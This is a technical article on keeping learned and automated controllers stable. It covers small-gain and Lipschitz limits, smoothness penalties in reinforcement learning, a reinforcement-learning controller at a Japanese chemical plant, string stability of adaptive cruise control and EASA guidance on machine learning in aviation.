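With a gain of K, measurement noise of 0.5 moves the actuator by 0.5K, so the lowest gain causes the least wear. But the lowest gain barely resists a steady push on the process. A gain of about 0.2 is best for keeping noise out of x, and a gain of 1.1 is ten times better against the push. The right choice depends on whether noisy sensors or real disturbances cause more trouble in the plant.

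The lower end of the range limits how far a designer can reduce a neural controller's sensitivity. Suppose the designer caps the controller's Lipschitz constant (the upper limit on its gain) at 0.09, and its command is zero at the target. The command can then offset at most 9 percent of x, while x grows by 10 percent, so training cannot make the loop settle.

### The small-gain condition

Most real processes are too complicated for such a direct calculation. The small-gain condition is a more general test. In words, a loop settles if a disturbance must shrink each time it travels round the loop, even in the worst case. As a formula,

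gain of the process × gain of the controller < 1.

The gain of the process here is the largest possible ratio between the size of its whole response over time and the size of the command sequence that caused it. For the process x(next) = 0.5x + u, this gain is 2, because a constant command of 1 eventually moves x by 2 and no other sequence has a larger effect relative to its size. Any controller with a gain below 0.5 therefore meets the condition. This includes a neural network, even if the designer knows only that its Lipschitz constant is below 0.5 and that its command is zero at the target.

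A direct calculation for u = −Kx shows that this loop settles for K between −0.5 and 1.5. The small-gain condition is stricter because it does not account for the direction of the response, so it must also cover a controller that pushes the wrong way, which fails at a gain of 0.5. A controller that pushes the right way can have up to three times the gain the condition allows before it fails.

The process in the first example grows by itself, so its gain is infinite and no controller can pass the test. An engineer can solve this by installing a simple conventional controller, u = −1.1x, and having a network add a correction. The two 1.1x terms cancel, so the next x equals the correction, and the process that the network controls has a gain of 1. Any correction with a gain below 1 is then safe. If the correction is proportional to x, the total gain is within 1 of 1.1, so it lies between 0.1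 and 2.1, as before.

Schoellig and colleagues list small-gain design among the methods that can be combined with a neural network model of a process to guarantee stability. The guarantee covers only one control loop. In a line of loops, such as cars following one another, each loop can settle while disturbances still grow from one to the next.

### Penalties on changing commands

The most common way to calm a learned controller is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever the command changes. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three versions. If a is the latest command and b, c and d are the ones before it, going back in time, the penalties are proportional to

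- (a − b)², for any change;
- (a − 2b + c)², for a change in the rate of change;
- (a − 3b + 3c − d)², for what engineers call jerk.

For a steady ramp of 0, 1, 2, 3, the simplest penalty is 1 and the other two are zero. For a command that alternates between 0 and 1, the three penalties are 1, 4 and 16, respectively. The jerk penalty therefore allows the controller to make a large, steady adjustment but strongly discourages oscillation.

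In four simulated tasks, the jerk penalty gave the smoothest commands. It reduced jerk by 78.8 percent for HalfCheetah, a running figure, and by 77.3 percent for Hopper, a hopping leg. The average reward fell by about 30 percent in both tasks, a loss that Ahmed and colleagues call modest. The reward rose slightly for a lunar lander. The comparison favours the jerk penalty because smoothness was measured by jerk and all three penalties had the same weight, even though the same oscillation incurs a penalty 16 times as large under one as under another. In a simulated building with two heating zones, smoother control made equipment switch 60 percent less often.

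The shape of the penalty also affects whether a controller favors large or small adjustments. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* considers penalizing either the size of each change or the logarithm of 1 plus that size. If the penalty is the size itself, one change of 1 and ten changes of 0.1 have the same total penalty. With the logarithm, the single change has a penalty of 0.69 and the ten small ones total 0.95, which favors making one large adjustment.

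In a January 2026 study, Kwak and Hwang put their penalty directly into the network's training instead of the reward. Earlier methods created artificial neighbours of each state, for example by adding random noise, and penalised differences between the commands for a state and its neighbours. Kwak and Hwang instead treat two states as similar if both could have followed from the same earlier state. A second output of the network predicts from the previous state which command will come next, and training pulls the actual command towards this prediction. Another term penalises changes in the command's rate of change.

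They tested the method on six standard simulated tasks: Hopper, a lunar lander, a pendulum, a reaching arm, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker. They used two training algorithms, PPO and SAC, and compared the method under each with the unmodified algorithm and three earlier smoothing methods, CAPS, L2C2 and Grad-CAPS. Their smoothness score adds up the oscillations in the command and gives more weight to fast ones, so a lower score means a smoother command.

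With PPO, the new method had the best (lowest) smoothness score in five of the six tasks, including one tie, and the highest reward in three. It lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3 percent compared with unmodified PPO, and by as much as 89.5 percent in Hopper. With SAC, it lowered the score by an average of 27.9 percent and had the best smoothness in four tasks and the highest reward in three.

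In a more realistic simulator with sensor noise, a robot arm's average error in reaching its target fell from 0.90 cm to 0.62 cm. In three other robot tasks, motion became smoother but reward did not improve significantly. Results for one of these, lifting a cube, varied more between training runs, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to smoothing that limited exploration.

### Network layers with a fixed limit

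A penalty lowers the gain at states that occur in training but doesn't guarantee a low gain elsewhere. A designer who needs a guarantee can build the limit into the network. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function with a slope of at most 1, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by this factor, which gives each layer, and therefore the whole network, a constant of at most 1. Multiplying both the network's input and its output by √L raises the limit to L.

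This guarantee holds however the training goes, but it can make the network much less sensitive than the limit allows. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5. Dividing the matrix by 2 changes these factors to 1 and 0.25. A signal in the weaker direction then shrinks to 1/64 of its size after three such layers. Orthogonal layers avoid this by keeping the factors at 1. Sandwich layers place the simple function between two matrices and constrain the matrices jointly, so that one may stretch a signal as long as the layer as a whole does not.

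Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, tested such limits on a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing up and balance. The best controller for this task reverses the torque abruptly at certain positions. A network without a limit learned these sharp boundaries and scored −153, where 0 is perfect. A network of sandwich layers with a Lipschitz limit of 4 scored −157, so the limit barely reduced performance under ideal conditions.

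When the measurements arrived 0.1 seconds late, the limited network could still keep the pendulum upright, but the unlimited one could not. The same happened when Barbara and colleagues added small measurement errors chosen to do as much harm as possible. These errors were at most 0.11, so a limit of 4 kept their immediate effect on the torque, which ranges from −1 to 1, to at most 0.44. But a tighter limit of 3 made control worse even without disturbances.

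The type of layer mattered as much as the limit. In the video game Pong, where the controller's only input is the screen image, very small amounts of noise in the image made an ordinary network lose. A sandwich network with a limit of 10 lost only at noise levels that would trouble a human player. Networks with spectral normalisation did not learn to win at any limit of 20 or below. Their measured sensitivity was far lower than the limit allowed, because the product of the layers' constants greatly overstated the sensitivity of the whole network.

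A Lipschitz limit also makes a controller easier to explain. Without one, two almost identical pendulum positions can lead to full torque in opposite directions, so explaining one command does little to explain the next. The limit rules out such reversals, but the slope can still vary, and the controller may respond strongly to the angle at one position and hardly at all a little further on. Wei and colleagues derive bounds on how quickly the slope of such networks can change. An operator could use these bounds to judge how far from the current state a description such as "one degree more means two percent less steam" remains roughly true.

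### Limits on how fast a command may change

An engineer can also leave the network unchanged and place a rate limiter between it and the actuator. The limiter keeps each command within a fixed amount of the previous one. This protects the actuator from abrupt changes whatever the network outputs, even for inputs unlike any in training. Kwak and Hwang also formally define smoothness over time as a cap on the change from one step to the next, but their training only discourages larger changes, while a limiter prevents them.

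The drawback is that a limiter adds delay, which can make a loop unstable. In the earlier process x(next) = 1.1x + u, with K = 1.1 and no noise, the controller without a limiter returns x to the target in one step from any starting point. If the command can change by at most 0.1 per step, the loop starting from x = 1 overshoots to −0.73 and takes 23 steps to settle. From x = 2, it swings to about −2.5, then to about 4.4, and the swings keep growing. By the time the command has turned x back toward the target, it is too strong, and the limiter keeps the controller from reducing it quickly enough to prevent overshoot.

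A test with small disturbances would not reveal this problem, because the limiter has no effect on changes of less than 0.1. For the same reason, it does not reduce low-level jitter. It therefore seems sensible to use a rate limiter as a backstop, to include it in the simulator during training, and to test the loop with the largest disturbances likely to occur.

### Does one limit suit every state?

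In a strict sense, the pendulum results support Kwak and Hwang's argument that one global limit can rule out the best controller, because the best controller for the pendulum makes abrupt reversals, which no finite limit allows. But the loss in performance was negligible at a limit of 4 and serious at 3, so a designer can't use the argument to predict how much a particular limit will reduce performance. Kwak and Hwang's own evidence on this point is weak. They attribute a drop in reward in Hopper, from 2,902 to 2,691, to excessive smoothing where the task needs rapid changes, but the standard deviation of those rewards was about 1,000.

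*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, gives better evidence. It distinguishes two causes of a changing command. The first is the real state moving along its path, which the controller responds to. The second is noise, which shifts the measured state, possibly in a direction in which the real state never moves. Many methods guard against noise by reducing the controller's sensitivity in all directions, which also suppresses responses that the task needs.

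Ahn and colleagues compared this approach with one that penalizes only command changes along the path. The two methods earned similar rewards in Hopper and the walker task under moderate smoothing, but the path-only penalty preserved much more of the reward under strong smoothing.

The reason a penalty along the path should help against noise is less obvious. Ahn and colleagues explain that the next state is partly random, so two different states can lead to the same next state. Training pulls the commands in both states towards the command in that next state, and so towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between two such commands is at most twice the average squared change in command along the path. The proof covers only pairs of states that can lead to the same next state. They expect this to include most pairs of nearby states, and their measurements generally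 agree.

Their method, CATS, uses this penalty and steadily increases its weight during training, so that the controller first learns the task and then learns to do it smoothly. CATS lowered the smoothness score, where lower is smoother, by an average of 63.2 percent across five tasks and two training algorithms, compared with the unmodified algorithms. The gains persisted with noisy measurements. In Hopper with SAC, noise of up to half each measurement's normal spread reduced the unmodified controller's reward from 2,656 to 1,114. With CATS, the reward fell from 3,046 to 1,846. CATS also reduced oscillation on a physical robot.

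The same experiments show that a smoother controller is not always better. In Hopper with PPO and the same amount of noise, Kwak and Hwang's method halved the oscillation but earned the same reward as the unmodified algorithm, 1,343. This comparison may be slightly unfair to the older method, because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS afresh but reused existing settings for most of its rivals. The trade-off remains with CATS. When Ahn and colleagues extended its effect to a wider range of states in the pendulum and lander tasks, sensitivity to noise fell further, but performance fell too.

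### Copying a controller that has guarantees

These training methods come with no proof that the whole loop will settle. Another approach is to train a network to imitate a controller that has such a proof. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the process to calculate the best sequence of commands for the near future. It applies the first command, takes a new measurement and calculates again. This method can keep temperatures or concentrations within set limits, but the repeated calculation may be too slow for simple hardware.

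*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) shows how a network can inherit the original controller's guarantees. Its main example is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations. The command sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1.00 and 1.50 moles per litre.

They first allow the network's command to differ from the original controller's by up to 0.05, a tenth of the range. They then design the original controller to tolerate an error of this size at every step. They estimate that such an error shifts the concentrations by at most 0.0025 in one step, and they allow another 0.001 for other disturbances. Because these errors can build up, the controller plans to stay further inside the permitted limits the further ahead it looks. Nine steps ahead, the margin is about 0.05 at each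 end of the permitted range, which runs from 0.05 to 0.45.

If the network's error never exceeds 0.05, the original proof now covers the network too. What remains is to show that the error stays this small at every state, including states that were not in the training data. Take any state and the nearest training point, at a distance of at most δ. Between the two, the original controller's command changes by at most its Lipschitz constant times δ, and the network's by at most its own constant times δ. At the training point itself, the two commands may differ by up to 0.01. The total error is therefore at most

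(3.15 + 3.5) × δ + 0.01,

where 3.15 is the constant of the original controller and 3.5 is that of the network. To keep this below 0.05, δ must be no more than about 0.006. This is the grid argument from the first section, applied to the difference between two controllers.

Alsmeier and colleagues needed 6.4 million training points to cover the four concentrations this densely. They limited the network's slope to 3.5 by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers after each training step and shrinking all the weights whenever the product exceeded 3.5. A lower limit would have required fewer points, but a network can't closely copy a controller with a slope of 3.15 if its own slope must stay well below that.

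In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, the largest difference between the two controllers was 0.00086, far below the permitted 0.05. Neither controller broke a limit. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per command on average, compared with 20.73 for the original.

The guarantee requires a process model that is smooth and accurate up to a known, bounded disturbance. The original controller's command must also vary smoothly except at isolated boundaries. The nearby training point must lie on the same side of any such boundary as the current state, which dense coverage alone does not ensure.

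The weakest assumption in the example is the constant of 3.15. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it from slopes at 10,000 points, and sampling can miss steeper parts. There is some room for error because the network matched its training data more closely than required. At its actual training error of 0.0014, the argument holds for a constant of up to about 4.6. If the true constant is higher than that, the network is not certified, however well it performed in the 100 runs.

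The method is also hard to scale. The 6.4 million points cover about 50 values of each of the four concentrations. With eight concentrations, the same density would require about 41 trillion points. The method is therefore best suited to small, well-understood parts of a plant.

### A learned controller in a live plant

Almost all the results come from simulations. The best-known exception in the chemical industry is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant at the time of the first trial, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article supported by the control-system supplier Yokogawa, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.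 Conventional controllers had not managed to do both.

The companies trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked its behaviour against plant data and sent it back for more training if they found its actions hard to explain. For six months, the controller only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and entered by hand if they agreed. This let the operators judge the controller before it could move a valve.

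The controller took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the column's products met the standard and that operators basically only had to monitor it. The trial then continued for about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40 percent less steam than manual control, and that the same model remained in use after the plant was modified. By 2026 it had been in routine operation for more than four years, and ENEOS said there had been no model-related problems.

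None of these three accounts includes a gain or Lipschitz constant for the controller, a measure of how much the valves move, or results from a test with disturbed measurements, so the controller's sensitivity to noise is unknown from them. The two technical papers Yokogawa cites for the algorithm are about a different process, vinyl acetate production. Four years of operation are good evidence that the loop settles under the conditions it has encountered, and better evidence than any of the simulations can provide. But they cannot show how it would respond to a faulty sensor or an unusual combination of readings.

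The plant's safety does not depend on the controller alone, because rule-based limits constrain its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off. Control Global does not say whether the rules limit how fast the valves may move. The companies already check the controller against recorded data, so they could easily add typical sensor noise to those records and publish the missing figure for how far the two valve commands move in response.

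## Adaptive cruise control: small speed changes that grow from car to car

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a speed the driver has chosen and, when a sensor detects a slower car ahead, adjusts the speed to keep a set gap. In a line of such cars, each controller responds to the motion of the car in front, and its own car's motion is the input to the controller behind. Small speed changes can grow as they pass down the line, so the tenth car may brake hard after the first slows only slightly, even if every controller works as its manufacturer intended.

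### String stability

A line of vehicles is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. The gain per car is the size of the speed change in a follower divided by its size in the car ahead, and these gains multiply along the line. At a gain of 1.2 per car, a change of 1 km/h becomes about 6.2 km/h after ten cars. At 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.35 km/h. With a gain of 1.2, cars at the back would stop long before the change reached the 237 km/h calculated for thirty cars. The result is a "phantom jam", which has no accident or roadworks at its front.

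The gain depends on how fast the disturbance oscillates. If the leader speeds up and slows down over ten minutes, the follower copies it almost exactly, so the gain is close to 1. If the leader's speed rises and falls every second, the follower hardly responds, and the gain is close to 0. Disturbances usually grow in between, when each cycle lasts tens of seconds. A line is string stable only if the gain is at most 1 at every frequency.

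A line of cars can amplify disturbances even when each car is stable on its own. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), a review of theory and road tests, gives the stability conditions for a simple controller that adjusts a car's speed towards a value suited to its current gap. Behind a leader at constant speed, a car with this controller always settles, however slow its response. But a line of these cars is string stable only if the time gap (the distance to the car ahead divided by the speed) is at least twice the response time. With a response time of 1 second and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, each car would settle behind a steady leader, but the line would still amplify disturbances.

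### Why a follower slows down more than the car ahead

Suppose the car ahead slows by 3 metres per second, and the follower starts to slow 1.5 seconds later. By then it has come 4.5 metres closer. If its controller keeps a time gap of 1 second, the correct gap at the new speed is only 3 metres shorter, so the follower is 1.5 metres too close. To regain that distance, it has to drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while. The next car has to respond to a larger drop in speed than the first follower did.

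With a time gap of 2 seconds, the correct gap would shrink by 6 metres, and the follower could slow down gently without undershooting. With a constant distance, the correct gap does not shrink, so any delay forces the controller to overshoot. Researchers therefore ruled out constant distances for ordinary ACC in the 1990s, according to Korbmacher and colleagues, and most systems now use a constant time gap.

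### Road tests of commercial systems

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers: two sedans, a hybrid hatchback and four SUVs. In most of the tests, a lead car drove a fixed pattern of speeds and one test car followed it using adaptive cruise control. Satellite receivers recorded both cars over more than 1,200 miles of driving.

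Manufacturers do not publish their control software, so the team fitted a simple rule to each car's behaviour:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed).

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the car's own speed multiplied by a time gap, T. The model also includes a delay in measuring the car ahead. It was fitted to each car at its closest and widest following settings, and all fourteen fits were string unstable, meaning that small speed changes grow from car to car.

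None was a borderline case. Without the delay, the general condition in the review by Korbmacher and colleagues becomes, for this rule,

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

With the fitted values, the left side is between about 0.3 and 0.9. The delay makes string stability even harder to achieve. When the delay is longer than T, no positive k₁ and k₂ can make the line string stable in this model. This was the case for the full-size sedan at its closest setting, where the fitted delay was 0.95 seconds and T was 0.82 seconds.

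The table shows how much the same sedan's gain, calculated from its fitted values, varies with the frequency of oscillation. It also gives the resulting speed change at the seventh follower when the leader's speed changes by 1 km/h.

| Time for one oscillation | Gain per car | Change at the seventh follower (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 60 seconds | 1.17 | 3 |
| 35 seconds | 1.28 | 5.6 |
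| 20 seconds | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| 10 seconds | 0.53 | 0.01 |

In a test that used only ten-second oscillations, this car would appear to damp disturbances very well. This also explains an apparent contradiction in an earlier study of a 2015 luxury electric car. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that the car's ACC was string unstable, yet some disturbances shrank along simulated lines of moderate length.

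To check the fitted models, the team drove seven of the sedans in a line behind a computer-controlled leader, all at the closest setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one before, and the last fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, so the system switched off and the driver had to take over. The speed drop had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, a gain of about 1.23 per follower. The fitted model underestimated this growth, predicting a lowest speed of about 33 mph.

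The line test covers only one model of car at one setting. At the widest setting, simulated disturbances also grew, but much more slowly. Gunter and colleagues did not compare the cars with human drivers, and they warn that ACC might still do better. Human drivers can also create jams without any outside cause, as happened in a well-known 2008 Japanese experiment when 22 drivers tried to keep a constant speed on a circular track.

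### Other tests, up to 2026

Tests of other cars agree with these results. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment at a Swedish test track in which five cars from four manufacturers had response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds and were string unstable. They also describe a 2021 experiment in Hungary in which ten cars were string unstable. On public roads in 2019, lines of more than three or four ACC cars became too unstable to drive safely. In the Czech Republic, AA4CC, a university control engineering group, found string instability in a line of cars volunteered by their owners.

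Older simulations were much more optimistic. Some predicted that traffic jams would almost disappear if a fifth of cars had ACC. They had to assume how the controllers behave, and evidently assumed more responsive ones than those on sale. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the slow response of commercial systems to manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving. Part of the delay may come from smoothing noisy sensor readings. Gunter and colleagues note that their fitted delays include any time the car spends on this. If so, smoothing that makes the ride more comfortable for one driver also makes drivers further back brake harder.

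Recent work mostly concerns cooperative ACC, in which cars also receive each other's speed or acceleration by radio and so respond with less delay. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) reports a physical experiment in which the leader of four connected vehicles deliberately slowed, and the line met the criterion for string stability. With only three followers, however, a small amplification would be easy to miss in noisy data. At a gain of 1.05 per car, a disturbance would grow by 16 percent over three followers and by 165 percent over twenty.

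*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) compares human drivers with ACC cars. The study takes recorded lines of human drivers and replaces the 24 followers with simulated ACC cars behind the same leader. It attributes a stabilising effect to the variability of human driving. However, the simulated cars all had identical settings, so they amplified the same oscillations most strongly. A mixture of car models would spread the growth over different oscillations, which might reduce the contrast with human drivers.

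### The CIRCLES experiment

A car with a suitable controller might damp the waves that a line of cars can amplify. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes experiments on a 260-metre circular track, where one controlled car among 21 or 22 smoothed out the waves that the human drivers had created. In November 2022, CIRCLES, a group of universities and carmakers, tested the idea by putting 100 specially controlled cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville.

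*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's two layers. A central computer collected traffic data and sent each car a target speed, and a controller in the car combined this target with the car's own measurements. The controller commanded the acceleration directly in the Toyotas, but could only change the settings of the built-in adaptive cruise control in the Nissans and Cadillacs. The commercial traffic data arrived about three minutes late, so the central computer also had to estimate how the waves had moved in the meantime.

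The group trained some of the controllers by reinforcement learning in a single-lane simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in which 4 percent of cars were controlled. The chosen combination of controllers raised fuel economy by 21 to 30 percent when a stop-and-go wave passed through, by 3 percent at a bottleneck, and not at all in free-flowing traffic. The group used these figures, which are not road measurements, to help choose controllers before the experiment.

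The clearest evidence from the road concerns just one of the 100 cars, a Toyota with a hand-designed controller described in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023). The controller aimed for a steadier speed instead of copying each change in the speed of the car ahead. When no traffic data were available, this target was roughly the average speed of the car ahead over the length of a typical wave. The car could therefore keep an even speed while the gap opened and closed. A separate safety rule took precedence whenever the gap became too short.

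Roadside cameras tracked all the cars in the area as one wave passed. The variance of speed was 52 percent lower among cars up to 400 metres behind the Toyota than among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead, so the typical deviation from the average speed fell by 31 percent, from 4.4 to 3.1 metres per second. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued unchanged. But oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the Toyota, and the variance among cars up to 1,400 metres behind it was 5 percent higher than among those ahead.

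The result shows that one car can flatten a wave locally, and how quickly the other drivers build it up again. The evidence is limited to one car, one wave and one run. It compares drivers ahead of the car with drivers behind it, who might have differed anyway, although the other lane makes this less likely. Vanderbilt University, one of the partners, said early on that a single car could influence up to 20 others. That is compatible with these distances, but the statement does not give the size of the influence.

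The effect of all 100 cars on fuel use is harder to establish. They made up only about 2 percent of local traffic, and nobody can observe the same morning's traffic without them. Nobody measured the fuel that the thousands of passing drivers burned, either. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), the project aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10 percent, and its estimates rely heavily on models that calculate fuel use from recorded motion. The abstract of *CIRCLES*, the final report to the US Department of Energy, gives the aim of considerably reducing fuel consumption but no figure for the fuel saved.

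### Following distance, road capacity and damping

The easiest way to make a line of cars string stable is to lengthen the time gap between them, but this reduces the number of cars a road can carry. The international ACC standard, ISO 15622, recommends time gaps from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. At 100 km/h, with cars 5 metres long, each lane can carry about 3,700 cars per hour at the shortest of these gaps and about 1,500 at the longest.

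The sedan in the line test would need far more than that. With the delay and gains fitted at its closest setting, T would have to rise from 0.82 to about 3.5 seconds, and the capacity at 100 km/h would fall from about 2,800 cars per hour to 900. Few drivers would accept such a gap, and other cars would keep moving into it. The manufacturer could instead make the controller respond more strongly to differences in speed, but this would also amplify sensor noise and make the ride rougher, and it cannot compensate for a delay longer than the time gap. Shortening the delay is the only change that makes the line more stable without using more road space.

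Radio links between cars, used in cooperative adaptive cruise control (ACC), permit much shorter gaps. In simulations of connected electric cars, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that disturbances grew at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above about 0.4 seconds. The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a maximum of about 4,000 cars per hour per lane if every car has cooperative ACC, while ordinary ACC is unlikely to change capacity noticeably. Equipping every car is a serious obstacle, and Korbmacher and colleagues doubt that cooperative systems will spread widely soon. They recommend improving the controllers in ordinary ACC.

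Another option is to accept some growth and limit the number of cars. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) treats amplification as unavoidable when cars keep a constant distance. It simulates lines of 30 vehicles and measures how much acceleration each controller demands, to find the line length at which the demand exceeds what a vehicle can safely deliver. This approach works for a convoy of known length, but on an ordinary motorway nobody controls how many ACC cars follow one another.

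Damping can also slow traffic. In the CIRCLES simulations, the learned controller that worked best against waves reduced the speed of free-flowing traffic from 72 to about 50 mph, so the group combined it with a different controller for high speeds.

### Do approval rules test a line of cars?

No vehicle approval rule seems to require a test with a line of cars. ISO 15622 recommends time gaps for the individual car, but these do not guarantee string stability. At 50 mph, the sedan's closest setting keeps a gap of about 1.2 seconds, well within the recommended range, yet the disturbance quadrupled over seven cars. The researchers who ran the 2021 tests in Hungary proposed functional requirements for string stability and warned that without them ACC could reduce safety and increase energy use. In the United States, the transport department's Volpe Center has published a guidance framework for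 testing strings of cooperative vehicles, but following it is not a condition for selling a car.

Consumer tests also focus on the equipped car and its driver. AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) found that drivers often had to intervene when using driver assistance systems in heavy traffic. It recommended better responses to cars that cut in, but made no recommendation about the traffic behind the equipped car.

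A useful approval test would need only two cars. A regulator could make the leader's speed oscillate slowly, then faster, and require that the follower's speed never vary more than the leader's. For identical cars, multiplying the ratio of the follower's speed variation to the leader's once for each following car gives a good estimate for a longer line. An occasional test with a full line would still be worthwhile, because in the experiment by Gunter and colleagues the real line did worse than the model fitted to pairs of cars predicted.

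### Other chains of automated systems

In a refinery, one distillation column often feeds the next, and each has its own controllers. As in a line of cars, a disturbance in the flow may grow from column to column even when engineers have tuned every controller so that its own column settles. A tank between two columns acts like a longer time gap between cars, because its level can rise and fall while its outflow stays even. Smoothing a measurement in one column adds a delay, which can again cause problems in later columns.

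In the line test, the ACC switched to manual control in the last car, where the disturbance was largest. The organisers could warn the test drivers by radio, but on an ordinary road a driver in that position would probably not know that the disturbance had begun with a drop of 6 mph seven cars ahead. In any chain where automatic systems hand over to people when pushed outside their normal range, the handover is likely to come when the disturbance is already large. An operator who sees only the last stage will also tend to look for the cause there.

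Other features are specific to traffic. Every car's input and output are speeds, so all the gains have the same units and are easy to compare. Each ACC car also responds mainly to the car ahead. In a bank, models that feed other models have different inputs and outputs, and one result may reach a decision along several paths. If each model runs once on a fixed set of data, there is no oscillation to amplify, so testing the whole chain once with slightly altered inputs is more informative than testing it at different frequencies. The CIRCLES remedy is also hard to apply to such a network. A single steady car works because the cars behind it in the lane cannot drive through it, but an error in a bank's data can bypass a stable model by another path.

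## Aircraft maintenance models: proving that outputs stay within limits

Road tests of adaptive cruise control show how cars responded to a few patterns of speed. For some models, a developer can use formal verification to prove that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. The proof uses the model's formulas, so it also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

Aircraft maintenance is one of the fields where engineers have tried to prove that a model's outputs stay within limits. Airlines often plan structural maintenance as if every aircraft in a fleet had a similar flight history, and assume the worst case. A model that estimates the wear on each aircraft would let them replace parts when that aircraft needs it. But if a small error in the recorded loads can change the estimate a lot, a worn part may stay in service too long. The calculation happens on the ground,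 so there is time for checks that would be too slow in flight.

### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs in the EU. Its concept papers on machine learning list objectives for companies seeking approval, with suggested evidence for each.

EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, published in December 2021, has two relevant objectives. Under LM-11, the company should analyse the stability of "the algorithms and of the trained model", but the suggested evidence concerns only changes in the training data, such as replaced samples or wrong labels. Under LM-12, the company should verify the model's robustness, including to sensor noise. In this guidance, output stability as defined in the first section therefore falls mostly under LM-12.

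The second issue of EASA's paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), separates these subjects more clearly.

| Subject | First issue (2021) | Issue 2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of changed training data on the learning algorithm | LM-11 | LM-11 |
| Effect of sensor noise on the trained model | LM-12 | LM-12, now called stability |
| Adverse conditions, such as fog or misleading inputs | LM-12 | LM-13, called robustness |
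| The same checks on the version installed in the product | IMP-08 | IMP-09 and IMP-10 |

The new LM-12 objective is for the company to verify the trained model's stability over the whole operational design domain, which is the full range of conditions the model is meant for, including rare and extreme cases. The objective sets no limit on how far an output may move, so the company has to justify its own.

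In another objective, LM-16, EASA asks the company to cover all pairs of operating parameters for accuracy. With 216 parameters, that makes 23,220 pairs, which a computer can work through. For stability, EASA asks for coverage of the whole domain, which no list of test cases can provide. In both issues, EASA describes formal methods as a promising source of evidence of robustness, but adds that these methods, the most rigorous available, currently seem "limited to local evaluations", that is, to small regions of the domain.

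### From guidance to law

The concept papers are not binding. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the general specifications to individual fields of aviation. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. That same month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

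EASA's summaries of the proposal discuss robustness only in general terms, so LM-12 in Issue 2 remains the clearest guide to what a company would have to show about sensor noise. A draft of Issue 3, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present.

The proposal also limits what companies may submit. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade magazine Halldale, quotes EASA as saying that it would initially restrict how critical an AI system's task may be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The second restriction makes formal verification much more useful, because a proof holds for one fixed set of weights and a model that kept learning would need a new proof after every update.

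NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU's AI Act, whose Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Like EASA's objectives, Article 15 sets no numerical limit on how much an output may change. It affects aviation indirectly, because Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to require that new aviation rules for AI safety components take the requirements for high-risk systems into account.

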